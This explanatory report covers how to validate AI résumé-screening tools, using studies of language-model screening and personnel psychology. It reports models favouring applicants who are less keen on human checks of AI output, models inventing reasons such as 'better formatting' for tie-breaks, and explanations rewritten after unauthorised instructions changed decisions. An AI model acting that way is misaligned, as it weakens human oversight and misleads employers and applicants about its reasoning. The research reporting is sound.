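Counting the criteria each applicant meets gives every criterion equal weight, as does sorting applicants in Ashby by the percentage met. At the support centre, someone who writes well and works weekends but has never fixed a fault would rank above an excellent fault-fixer who meets only that one requirement. According to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a model's judgement on one criterion also shifts depending on which others it assesses at the same time. The manager could therefore add "works weekends" and find that some applicants' marks for fault-finding had changed.

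### Preferences nobody wrote down

Language models can give weight to things that an operator would never think to mention. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite only the self-introduction in each of 566 real résumés, producing four versions. The candidate trusted AI in the first, used it pragmatically in the second, and didn't mention it in the third. In the fourth, the candidate knew AI well but stressed checking its output and leaving decisions to people. Seven screening models then chose between versions of the same résumé.

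All seven models preferred each of the other versions to the cautious one overall. Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose the pragmatic version over the cautious one 72 percentage points more often than the reverse. A support centre that wants agents to check an AI's suggested replies before sending them would therefore undermine its own goal by using such a model to screen applicants. The preference had a limited effect in more realistic comparisons between different people, where differences in qualifications mattered more, so it is most likely to decide between applicants who are otherwise similar.

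An earlier study suggests that models' default idea of a good candidate is a generic "ideal worker". Fu and Shi (2025), in *You Are Rejected!*, gave 12 models a personality questionnaire for software engineers and compared their answers with a company's reference answers. On a 1-to-9 agreement scale, the reference answer was 3 for both "I long for success" and "I am ready to make important decisions at any time". The company apparently wanted people who would finish their tasks on time and leave the big decisions to others. Most of the models tended to agree with everything. Correlations between the models' answers were mostly above 0.7, but for 11 of the 12 models, the correlation with the reference answers was between 0.16 and 0.53.

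Fu and Shi also asked nine models to act as HR managers and assess completed questionnaires. No model rejected any candidate. Seven recommended the candidate who gave the company's own reference answers only "with reservations", while GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat strongly recommended every candidate.

The study is weak evidence about screening because the researchers used a single questionnaire, ran each model once and included no résumés. They also had no evidence that people who give the reference answers make better engineers, so the company's target may itself have been wrong. The study does support the narrower claim that a model is unlikely to infer unusual preferences that an employer hasn't stated.

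Preferences that the operator never wrote into the instructions can also change when a vendor replaces the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with White names 2.1 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured candidates with Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no reliable difference.

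More recent models may show little of this preference. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and three other models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a reliable difference. Even so, if an operator used the same prompt from 2023 to 2026, the tool's objective could have favoured one group, then the other, then neither.

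### How well models apply the stated requirements

A model with sensible weights can still misread a résumé. In the most detailed test of this, Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories, mainly for technology jobs, from Greenhouse's public listings. They used language models to divide each description into required and preferred qualifications and to write a base résumé that met exactly the required ones. They made weaker résumés by removing one, two or three required qualifications at random, and stronger ones by adding the same number of preferred qualifications.

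To create equally qualified pairs, the researchers reworded the base résumé and gave the two copies different signals of race or gender, such as a name or an award from a professional association. They used two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to generate the variants in case a screening model favoured its own writing. They checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors.

The screening model could pick either applicant or decline to choose. Castleman and colleagues defined two measures:

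- criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the model picks the stronger applicant ÷ all unequal pairs
- discriminant validity = equal pairs in which the model declines to choose ÷ all equal pairs

The table gives criterion validity by the number of qualifications separating the two applicants. Ranges show the results for résumés generated by the two models. The last column gives discriminant validity for software engineering jobs.

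| Model | One apart | Two apart | Three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 90% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 18% |

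The first column probably matters most, because when hundreds of people apply for a job, many of those near the cut-off will differ by a single qualification. When applicants differed by that little, even the best model failed to pick the stronger one in roughly one pair in ten.

The two measures have to be read together, because a model that always declined to choose would get 0% on the first and 100% on the second. Llama 3.3 70B came fairly close to doing this. It handled equal applicants well but failed to choose in many pairs where one applicant was clearly stronger. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, nearly always picked someone. When the typical model made an error on an unequal pair, it declined to choose 93% of the time and picked the weaker applicant 7% of the time.

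A model's refusal to choose between equally qualified applicants does little harm if a recruiter then reads both résumés. But many tools have to rank every applicant, so they would have to break the tie. When models did choose between equals, they sometimes invented a reason. In a manual check, Castleman and colleagues found explanations in which the model wrote that the applicants were equally qualified and then cited "better formatting", although the résumés had similar formatting.

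Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning greatly affected some models. When a person rephrased it, Gemma 3 12B's criterion validity for software engineers fell from 96% to 69%, while its discriminant validity rose from 37% to 89%. The new wording seems to have made the model less likely to choose a candidate. GPT-5's criterion validity stayed at 94% with all three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4's also stayed steady, but with one rewording the model declined to choose between equally qualified candidates in 72% of pairs instead of 95%. An operator who edits a prompt only to make it more polite could change how the tool treats close cases.

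When the researchers adapted real résumés from Reddit, criterion validity fell from its level in the main test by an average of six percentage points for nurse practitioners and nine for software engineers. It was also slightly lower for soft skills such as passion and curiosity (81%) than for educational credentials (85%), so a support centre can expect more errors when it screens for patience than when it screens for a degree.

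A résumé's presentation can affect a language model's screening decisions even when the facts stay the same. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested this with 102 invented candidates in 17 occupations, whose résumés were each written in several ways. One version was wordier, another used paragraphs instead of bullet points, a third had smoother AI-style prose, and a fourth imitated the damage that occurs when software extracts text from a file. An automatic check excluded versions that changed the facts. The best of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate a higher score in 78% of pairs. Yet 30% of its decisions between two candidates changed when only the presentation did, and for the other models this figure ranged from 29% to 46%.

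Those models are small and old. The figures also overstate the damage, because a changed decision can correct an earlier mistake, and breaking a tie by one point counts as a change. Simple keyword matching changed only 4–5% of its decisions but picked the stronger candidate less than half the time, so consistency alone is not a reason to trust a tool.

### What "criterion validity" means in these tests

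In personnel psychology, criterion validity is how well a measure predicts an outcome, such as job performance. Castleman and colleagues use the term for how often a model prefers the applicant who meets more of the job description. Nobody in their data was hired, so their measure does not test how well the model predicts job performance.

A figure of 0.96 in their sense is a share of pairs and can't be compared with a correlation with job performance. An HR manager who mistook it for such a correlation would think the tool more than twice as good as a structured interview, which averages 0.42.

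The researchers also assume in their definition that the job description is correct, so a model can score perfectly by following a mistaken one. They accept that doing well on their measures is necessary but not sufficient for validity in practice. These constructed pairs are still useful to an employer without outcome data.

The unequal pairs also leave out the problem of weights. In each pair, one applicant has everything the other has and more, so the test has a definite right answer. But this limits the test to easy comparisons, which made up 11% of pairs in the earlier example. A model could get every such pair right and still rank good writers above good fault-fixers in a way the manager would reject.

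### Output format as a hidden setting

Vendors usually decide whether a model returns a score, a yes or no, or a ranking, and operators may not realise that this choice affects the result. Roy and colleagues compared six output formats using their 210 résumés and four open-weight models, which anyone can download. The résumés were for 14 jobs in India, ranging from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. Each job had a baseline résumé that met the requirements and 14 variants with one to three required qualifications removed or preferred ones added.

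The formats were a decision to shortlist or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. The table shows the share of jobs in which removing required qualifications made the model shortlist the applicant less often or lowered the average score.

| Model | Shortlisting, one removed | Shortlisting, three removed | Score, one removed | Score, three removed |
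|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 14% | 79% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 36% | 86% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 86% | 79% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% | 100% |

For the backend software engineer role, for example, MiniMax-M3 gave the baseline résumé an average of 72.0 points. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones raised it to 81.2. But when asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model shortlisted every version every time, so an employer using those decisions would have seen no difference between the résumés.

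The comparison slightly favors scores, because any drop in the average counts, however small, and random variation alone would lower a score about half the time. Each of the 14 jobs also shifts the result by seven percentage points. But the gap between 0% and 79% for Nemotron is too large for either problem to explain.

MiniMax-M3's 26% detection rate, mentioned earlier, came from a checklist. The model's overall scores fell in 93% of jobs after the same three removals, so they evidently reflected gaps that the checklist marks missed. An operator who chose the checklist because recruiters can inspect each mark could end up with the less accurate assessment.

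The answers counted as correct here are less certain than those in a mathematics test. The researchers showed pairs of résumés to 15 people with expertise in the relevant fields, who agreed with the intended order in 80% of their judgements. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be defensible.

The order of applicants matters when a model sees several at once. In pairs, all four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Nemotron picked it 58% more often there and DeepSeek 45% more often, and both chose it less than half the time when it came first. In groups of four, the strongest résumé did best when it was listed last. Vohra and Ravikiran found the opposite preference in their newer models, which moved the first-listed of four candidates up by an average of 0.11 places. This effect is small, but at least as large as any effect of race or gender they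 measured in the rankings. If a tool lists applicants by when they applied, application time could become part of what the tool selects for.

Scoring applicants one at a time avoids this problem, but switching between scoring and ranking can also change how much weight a model gives each attribute. When Hoffmann and colleagues asked Gemini to rank three freelancers instead of scoring each one, matching skills became by far the most important attribute, and experience and reputation lost much of their influence. Education and the gender or ethnicity suggested by a name counted for more. The researchers suggest that such details make little difference to a single score but can separate candidates who are otherwise similar.

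A model's stated reasons are only a partial check on how it carried out an operator's instructions. Roy and colleagues looked for contradictions between a model's decision, its marks for each requirement and its explanation, mostly while testing whether unauthorised instructions could change the outcome. A new contradiction appeared in all 93 cases where the decision changed. In one, the model marked an unmet requirement as met and rewrote its explanation to match. Where the decision stayed the same, new contradictions appeared in only 8 of 2,098 comparisons. These counts exclude contradictions already present in the model's ordinary assessment, so they don't measure how often ordinary explanations are wrong. An explanation can also agree with a decision without revealing what caused it.

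### What better models can and cannot fix

Many of the errors above should become rarer, because the models in these studies date from 2023 to 2026 and stronger ones have followed. In the tests by Castleman and colleagues, larger and newer models generally read résumés more accurately, and GPT-5 handled rewording that badly affected Gemma 3 12B. The five models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested ranked candidates as equal whenever the applications differed only in a name, a hobby or a neighbourhood. This task was easier than Castleman's, since the text was otherwise identical and the prompt allowed ties, but older models might well have failed it.

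Missing weights are harder to fix by improving the model. A stronger model may make better guesses from the job description, and it could ask the operator when two requirements conflict. But it can't tell from a résumé whether this centre's customers can wait until Monday for an answer. If the prompt doesn't say, a stronger model will still rely on its own assumption, though it may explain its choice more convincingly.

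A wrong instruction can do more harm when a model follows it more accurately. In the earlier example, faster applicants tended to do worse work. If a model's scores correlated 0.5 with speed, selecting the top 10% by score would lower average quality by 0.26 standard deviations. A more accurate model, with a correlation of 0.9, would lower it by 0.47.

If experience with unfamiliar faults correlates 0.6 with solving customers' problems, the same improvement in the model would raise the gain from 0.53 to 0.95 standard deviations with the corrected prompt. A test of how accurately the model follows instructions would show the same improvement with either prompt.

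## Kinds of validation evidence and what each can reveal

The support-centre manager now has two prompts, one asking for speed and one for experience with unfamiliar faults, and the model can follow either. To find out which prompt selects better agents, the centre has to validate its use of the scores. SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) are official guidelines for employment testing in the United States. They call for theory as well as evidence to support each proposed use of a score, as Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021) point out in *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*.

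Validation is an argument for using a tool to make a particular decision, and no software is valid in general. A vendor that calls its tool "validated" still has to explain for which job, applicants and decision. For example, a support centre might argue that its higher-scoring applicants will solve more customers' problems, so recruiters can safely reject the lowest scorers without reading their résumés. Evidence from a bank's call centre might not support this. Evidence that is good enough for deciding whose résumé to read first might also be too weak for rejecting people unread.

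Any such argument needs a reasonably stable score. Zhao and Wei describe an audit of two commercial systems that infer personality. The researchers tested 94 people and found that the results changed materially when they varied things such as the file format or the time of testing. But stability isn't enough, because the speed prompt might score every applicant consistently and still pick the wrong agents.

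### Content evidence

Content evidence shows whether what a tool looks for matches what the job requires. It normally starts with a job analysis. At the support centre, an analyst would watch agents at work, interview them and read old tickets to list their tasks. Experienced agents and supervisors would rate each task for how often it comes up and how much a mistake matters. They would then list the knowledge and skills each task requires and mark the ones a new agent needs on the first day, since the centre can teach the rest.

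Tippins and colleagues report that employers often skip the task ratings and ask experts only about skills. Rating the tasks first is supposed to keep the experts thinking about the real job instead of a stereotype. Little research has tested whether this works, but rating the tasks takes the centre perhaps an hour.

The panel can then judge each of the operator's requirements. A common method comes from the psychologist Lawshe, who in 1975 proposed asking experts to rate an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The content validity ratio is

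CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2),

where N is the number of experts and nₑ is the number who answer "essential". It runs from −1, when nobody does, to +1, when everybody does, and is zero when exactly half do.

Suppose ten people who know the support centre's work rate "high-volume queue experience", and four call it essential. The ratio is (4 − 5) / 5 = −0.20, so the requirement fails. The experience could still be useful, and the manager might keep it as a low-weighted preference, but the result doesn't support using it to reject applicants.

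A positive ratio may also be too low, because a few experts can agree by chance. Ayre and Scally (2014, *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*) calculated how many must agree to make chance an unlikely explanation, using the usual 5% threshold. On a panel of ten, at least nine must agree, which gives a ratio of 0.80. If each expert had tossed a coin, at least nine would have answered "essential" 1.1% of the time, and at least eight would have done so 5.5% of the time, just above the 5% threshold. A panel of five has to be unanimous, while 26 out of 40 is enough. Ayre and Scally also warn against a table published in 2012 with thresholds that are too low.

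This procedure is good at catching requirements that don't belong, such as a rule against employment gaps. It can also identify missing requirements if the experts are allowed to add to the list. It needs no data on anyone's later performance, which makes it especially useful for tools that follow stated requirements.

Expert ratings of whether each requirement is essential reveal little about weights, because the experts judge each requirement separately. Speed and fault-finding could both get a content validity ratio of 1.00, and the manager still wouldn't know whether to weight them 60 and 40 or the other way round. An essential requirement may also be useless for choosing between applicants, if they all meet it. For example, all ten experts would probably agree that an agent must speak the customers' language, but every applicant may already speak it.

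The panel can also share the operator's mistake. If the manager opens the meeting by explaining that the centre judges agents by how many tickets they close, the experts may correctly answer that speed is essential to closing tickets. To avoid this, the analyst has to ask about the purpose of the work before asking what it requires.

Vendors' ready-made lists of competencies (broad skills such as "communication") are a poor substitute. According to Tippins and colleagues, test publishers frequently leave out competencies that their own tests don't measure, so an operator who picks from such a list may never see the missing requirement. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, is a better place to start, but it describes support agents in general, not those at this centre.

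### Criterion-related evidence

Criterion-related evidence shows whether people who score higher on the tool do better on some measure of work, usually as a correlation. To calculate it, an analyst converts both measures to standard scores, multiplies each person's two scores together and averages the products. Someone one standard deviation above average on the tool and half a standard deviation above average at work contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Someone above average on one measure and below average on the other contributes a negative product, which lowers the correlation.

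In a predictive study, the centre scores applicants, hires some of them and measures their work months later. Ideally, nobody sees the scores until then. Otherwise the centre will hire mainly high scorers, which causes range restriction, and knowing the scores may influence supervisors' ratings.

A concurrent study instead scores the centre's current agents and compares those scores with how well they do their jobs now. The centre could do this in a week. But current agents differ from applicants because they got through the old hiring process and have learned on the job. If their résumés now mention faults they learned to fix at the centre, a tool might seem to predict good work when it is partly detecting what they learned by doing it.

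Outcome-trained tools also need cross-validation, which means testing a model on people whose data it didn't learn from. Tippins and colleagues mention that machine-learning models may use 30 variables for every person, while traditional studies might have 30 people for every variable. With 150 agents, that would be 4,500 variables, and some would correlate with good performance by chance. The developer might train the model on 120 agents and test it on the other 30. If the correlation falls from 0.70 to 0.15, the model mostly learned chance patterns. A common variant splits the agents into five groups and tests the model on each group in turn after training it on the other four.

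Cross-validation would expose the problem with learning from three star agents who all happen to have worked in hotels. It is less reliable if the developer tries fifty models and reports only the one that did best in the test, because that result may have been due to chance. It also doesn't test whether the criterion is right, because the same criterion is used for the agents in training and in the test.

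An employer also needs to know how much a tool adds to what it already does. Zhao and Wei want developers to compare their tools with a strong existing procedure instead of a weak prompt. If two predictors correlate r₁ and r₂ with the criterion and r₁₂ with each other, the best weighted combination of them correlates

R = √[(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)].

Suppose recruiters' quick reading of résumés correlates 0.30 with how many of an agent's fixes last, and the tool's score correlates 0.25. If the reading and the score correlate 0.6 with each other, combining them raises the correlation only to 0.31. If they are uncorrelated, combining them raises it to 0.39. The tool may still be worth buying to save time, even if it adds little to prediction.

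### Validating against the operator's own proxy

A criterion-related study can catch an operator's mistake only if the criterion doesn't contain the same mistake. Suppose the centre tests both prompts on its agents and has two measures of their work:

| Prompt | Correlation with tickets closed | Correlation with lasting fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for speed | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Asks for experience with unfamiliar faults | 0.05 | 0.45 |

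A manager who thinks good agents are fast will naturally use tickets closed as the criterion. The speed prompt then scores higher in the validation study, 0.50 to 0.05. But by the formula for the gain from selection, hiring the top 10% of applicants would improve lasting fixes by 0.35 standard deviations with the speed prompt and by 0.79 with the other prompt. A manager who relied on the successful validation study would give up more than half of the possible improvement.

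The same thing happens when an employer checks a tool against its recruiters' opinions. If the recruiter who asked for speed also judges the shortlist, they will rate fast applicants highly. Zhao and Wei therefore recommend testing against later, job-relevant results instead of recruiters' agreement alone. They add that agreement with a single recruiter means little unless the study also reports how much recruiters disagree with each other.

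A tool can even produce the results that seem to confirm it. An applicant gets an interview only if a recruiter opens the application and then likes it:

P(interview) = P(opened) × P(interview | opened).

Suppose recruiters open 90% of the applications at the top of the tool's list and 10% of those at the bottom, and interview 30% of the applicants whose applications they open in each group. Then 27% of the top group get interviews, compared with 3% of the bottom group. An analyst who used interviews as the criterion would find that the tool predicts them very well, although the recruiters thought both groups equally good.

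The criterion therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on the operator's settings. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) covers a programme to measure how well American service members did their jobs. According to the report, researchers have to show that a performance measure is valid, reliable and relevant to the organisation's goals before they use it to judge a test. At the support centre, someone other than the operator should probably propose the criterion, and the panel that rated the requirements could also review it, preferably before anyone sees which prompt it favours.

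ACT (2017), an American testing organisation, accepts training results, product quality or product quantity as measures of performance, as long as the measure is relevant to the job. The centre therefore can't rule out tickets closed merely because it measures quantity. Tippins and colleagues note that some criteria, such as staff turnover and theft, count as relevant to any job without a job analysis. Such a criterion is easy to defend, but a tool that predicts who will stay may be no help in identifying who will solve problems.

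Psychologists disagree about whether a strong correlation is enough by itself. Some consider an explanation optional if the scores predict something the employer cares about. Tippins and colleagues give the example of a model that finds that coursework in theology predicts success in sales. The finding may be right, in which case an employer that ignored it would lose useful information. But they also describe a hypothetical company where leadership experience predicts managers' ratings partly because men get more chances to lead. Selecting for leadership experience there would be a bad rule even though the correlation is real. Asking why a requirement should matter is often the only step in a validation study that could make someone doubt the criterion, so an employer that skips it is relying entirely on having chosen the right outcome.

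### Construct evidence

Construct evidence shows whether a score reflects the attribute in its name. If the tool gives applicants a "fault-finding" score, the score should correlate with other measures of fault-finding, which is convergent evidence. It should be largely unrelated to things that have nothing to do with fault-finding, which is discriminant evidence. (This is broader than the "discriminant validity" that Castleman and colleagues measured.)

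The centre could ask 100 applicants to diagnose an unfamiliar fault on a test system. Suppose the tool's fault-finding score correlates 0.15 with their performance and 0.50 with résumé word count. The tool is then mainly rewarding people who write a lot. This could easily happen. Tippins and colleagues point out that more outgoing applicants may give more detail, and so supply more of the keywords that a tool counts as signs of other qualities.

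Employers can get some of this evidence without testing anybody, by examining what a model has learned to reward. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, cites a model for scoring a customer-service exercise that relied on words such as "discount", "apologize" and "resolve". A manager who saw that list might ask whether frequent apologies indicate that a candidate is solving problems or failing to solve them.

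Construct evidence can't show that the measured attribute matters to the job. A tool that measured speed perfectly would pass every test of this kind even if speed didn't matter to the job, because its scores would agree with other measures of speed and reflect nothing else. According to Campion, several studies found that machine-learning scores correlate with people's answers to personality questionnaires, but none had yet shown that those scores predict job performance. For language models, it is uncertain even whether the scores measure personality well. Zhao and Wei report a study of transcripts from assessment centres, where candidates do exercises while assessors watch. A language model's scores for personality traits were fairly consistent when repeated but agreed only modestly with established measures.

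### Evidence on consequences

Employers also need to know how using a score affects applicants. The most common check is the adverse impact ratio, which divides the selection rate of a minority group by that of the majority. If 30 of 200 Black applicants and 100 of 400 white applicants pass the screen, the rates are 15% and 25%, and the ratio is 0.60.

A low adverse impact ratio gives an employer a reason to re-examine the tool's settings and can help it find an error it would otherwise have missed. A rule against employment gaps, for example, may exclude far more women than men. But an acceptable ratio doesn't show that the tool selects good workers. Tippins and colleagues observe that a random-number generator could shrink a large pool of applicants quickly and without adverse impact.

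Overall figures can also hide differences within a group. Zhao and Wei describe an audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment agency. The audit found parity between men and women overall, but disparities by age, salary level and combinations of characteristics.

A second check, for differential prediction, tests whether the same score means the same thing in each group. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, set out the usual method, which fits the equation

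Y = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃SG.

Y is the criterion, S is the score, and G is 1 for members of a given group and 0 for everyone else. If b₂ differs from zero, members of that group do better or worse at work than others with the same score. If b₃ differs from zero, the relationship between score and work performance is steeper in one group than in the other.

Suppose the centre uses problems solved per day as the criterion and compares agents who use screen readers (G = 1) with those who don't (G = 0). It finds Y = 5 + 0.1S + 2G, where Y is problems solved per day and S is the tool's score. At a score of 60, agents who use screen readers solve 13 problems a day and the others solve 11, so the tool underrates the first group. If the centre uses tickets closed as the criterion instead, the coefficient on G could easily be zero, because agents who take longer over each ticket get lower scores and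 also close fewer tickets. The test would then show no bias, because the score and the criterion undervalue the same people in the same way.

Changing the model to equalise selection rates doesn't fix a wrong target. Zhang and colleagues prove that adjusting a non-linear model to reduce group differences creates differential prediction, unless the unadjusted model already met the employer's limit. When they instead included more high-performing minority employees in the training data, group differences fell only slightly and the model became slightly less accurate.

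### Which evidence catches which error

The table brings these methods together. It has two columns for criterion-related studies, because the choice of criterion makes such a large difference.

| Operator's error | Content evidence | Study against the operator's proxy | Study against a justified criterion | Construct evidence | Subgroup results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant requirement, such as no employment gap | Likely to catch it | Only if it is irrelevant to the proxy too | Yes, if tested separately | No | If it excludes one group more often |
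| Part of the goal left out, such as lasting fixes | Yes, if experts can add requirements | No | Shows a weak result, but not why | No | Rarely |
| Wrong weights, such as 60 for speed | Unlikely | No, and may favour them | Yes, by comparing sets of weights | No | If groups differ on the overweighted skill |
| Wrong outcome to learn from, such as tickets closed | Yes, if experts review the outcome | No | Yes | Unlikely | Only with a fairer criterion |
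| Résumé phrase that doesn't reflect the skill | Sometimes | Sometimes | Shows a weak result, but not why | Yes | Sometimes |
| Chance similarities among star employees | If the tool reveals what it matches | Yes, with new people | Yes, with new people | Likely | Sometimes |

A study against a justified criterion catches the most errors, but it is the hardest to carry out, and a weak correlation doesn't show which setting to change. Content evidence is cheaper, and an employer with little data on its staff can still learn a lot from it. It usually identifies the faulty line in the specification. The main exception is wrong weights, which only results from work can reveal with any confidence.

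### What reviews of machine-learning tools find

Campion, a management professor at Purdue University, reviewed nearly 20 studies published since 2016 and concluded that there is enough evidence to support using machine learning in hiring. The models scored applications, interviews and assessments about as consistently as trained people. Their scores matched human raters' scores as well as human raters' scores matched each other, with agreement of around 0.60. Where researchers compared the models' scores with later results, such as supervisors' ratings or turnover, the correlations were about 0.20 before correction for statistical problems in the data and 0.40 after, similar to those for tests of mental ability. None of the studies found that machine learning increased adverse impact.

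Even a correlation of 0.20 can be worthwhile when software does the scoring cheaply. One of the studies reported savings of $200,000 a year in assessors' time.

Campion also argues that machine learning is incapable of subjectivity because it scores every candidate in the same way. This is true of scoring by conventional models once they are set up, though language models can vary between runs. But somebody has to choose the target, and that choice can be subjective. The review partly accepts this, since it warns that a model will reproduce any bias in its training data, and that employers shouldn't train one on past hiring decisions unless those decisions were valid.

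The favourable findings come mostly from models that specialists built and tested for a particular purpose. Several of the review's caveats apply to an operator who instead types criteria into a vendor's form. Campion advises employers to evaluate generic vendor products rather than assume they are accurate, and finds almost no independent research on how well machine learning matches candidates to jobs, although vendors sell this widely. The review also calls résumés a deficient source of information, because applicants choose what to include, and doesn't recommend that laypeople use language models to score candidates at the current stage of research. Language models have improved since mid-2025, but evidence about operators' choices is still missing.

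Tippins and colleagues are more critical, but they wrote four years earlier, when there were fewer studies. They raise 11 concerns, including tools with no theory behind them, skipped job analyses, and technical reports that omit how developers cleaned the data or chose the algorithm. Content evidence is often missing for AI-based tools, or only supplements a correlation. They don't count how many products have each fault, so their view that many or most AI tools lack adequate documentation is a professional judgement.

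In their account, managers who believe they know a job well are hard to persuade that it needs analysing. Some buy a "sales test" for a sales job because they assume all sales jobs are alike. A support-centre manager who has spent ten years answering calls might make the same assumption about support jobs, and so misspecify what a hiring tool should optimize.

The two reviews conflict less than their tone suggests. One mainly covers what machine learning achieved in published studies, and the other covers products whose developers often publish nothing. An employer could accept that such models can predict performance as well as traditional tests and still have no reason to trust its own tool's current settings.

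### Matching the claim to the evidence

Zhao and Wei arrange the evidence for recruitment systems in six levels. Each level supports a broader claim than the one below it, and good results at a lower level can't replace missing results at a higher one.

| Level | What it concerns | Example of a claim at the support centre | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A document | The software read this résumé correctly | Accuracy of extraction, with the source of each fact |
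| L2 | A pair (one applicant, one job) | This applicant meets the stated requirements | A clearly defined label, with errors by group |
| L3 | A list | The shortlist includes the good applicants in the pool | Checks of the whole pool by independent judges |
| L4 | A selection decision | The score is fit for deciding who gets an interview | Job-related validity, adverse impact and differential prediction |
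| L5 | The workflow | Recruiters can notice and correct the tool's mistakes | Logs of actions, corrections, costs and recovery from errors |
| L6 | Outcomes | The centre ends up with better agents | Follow-up from offer to performance and retention |

The levels rank claims by scope and consequences, so a careful L2 study can be better research than a careless L6 one. The tests of language models by Roy and colleagues and by Castleman and colleagues mostly support claims at L2, where a mistake in the operator's requirements can't show up. Such a mistake could show up at L3 if the judges work from their knowledge of the job instead of the operator's list. At L4, an employer has to defend the requirements.

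Few of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei selected for their map of the field reach the top level. One is an experiment with AI voice interviews for customer-service-type work, which randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications. The AI conducted interviews, but human recruiters made the decisions. Compared with human interviewers, AI interviewers raised the rate of job offers by 12%, and raised both the number of applicants who started work and the number who stayed at least a month by 18%.

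Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the AI interviews caused the difference, but it doesn't show whether offers and one-month retention were the right outcomes to measure. The researchers also looked at productivity, which is presumably closer to what an employer wants. They found no meaningful difference, but had productivity records for only some of the people hired.

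## Validating with few hires and missing outcomes

Most operators can't convincingly test whether their tool's scores predict good work, even if they have chosen the right measure of it. The support centre in the running example hires only 20 people a year and never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job.

### How many hires a study needs

Statisticians use "power" for the chance that a study detects a correlation that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no correlation. The number of people they need is roughly

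n = (2.802 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)].

Here r is the true correlation, and 2.802 is the sum of 1.960 for the 5% threshold and 0.842 for 80% power. Detecting a correlation of 0.20 takes about 194 hires with outcomes, which the centre would need almost ten years to make. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes about 783, or 39 years of hiring. By then the vendor would have replaced the model many times. Detecting a harmful tool takes just as long, since the formula gives the same number of hires for −0.10 as for 0.10.

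A concurrent study of the centre's 150 current agents would be much faster, but it could still easily miss a useful tool:

| Agents in the study | Chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 | Chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (one year's hires) | 13% | 7% |
| 60 (three years' hires) | 33% | 12% |
| 150 (all current agents) | 69% | 23% |
| 194 | 80% | 28% |

A small study that does find a correlation can also mislead by exaggerating it. With 20 agents, a correlation has to reach 0.44 to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the true correlation is 0.20, an estimate can pass only if it is more than double the true figure. If the centre observed exactly 0.20, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.27 to 0.59, a range that includes both a harmful tool and an excellent one.

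The manager also wants to know which of two prompts is better, and that can take more data than showing that one works. If the two prompts' scores correlate with lasting fixes at 0.20 and 0.45, as in the earlier example, but not with each other, the centre would need about 210 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most changes to a prompt would make a much smaller difference, which would take more agents to detect.

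### Applicants with no outcomes

Economists call the second difficulty, missing outcomes, the "selective labels" problem because an employer sees results only for the people it selects. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) faced it at a Fortune 500 company whose recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, so the company had no interview results for those people.

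When an employer hires high scorers, its staff have similar scores, and the range restriction makes the score look less useful than it was among applicants. The standard correction is

R = rU / √[1 + r²(U² − 1)],

where r is the correlation among the people hired, R is the estimate for all applicants, and U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of the hired group. Suppose the centre hires everyone in the top half of the tool's ranking. The spread of scores among its agents is then 0.60 of the spread among applicants, so U is 1 / 0.6 = 1.67. If the centre observes a correlation of 0.20, the corrected figure is 0.333 / 1.035 = 0.32.

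Range restriction also means the study needs more people. If the centre could hire applicants regardless of score, it would need about 74 people to detect a correlation of 0.32. Because it hires only from the top half, the correlation it has to detect falls to 0.20, which requires 194 people. The correction formula doesn't recover the lost information. With 194 agents, the plausible range around an observed correlation of 0.20 is 0.06 to 0.33, and the correction widens this to 0.10 to 0.51.

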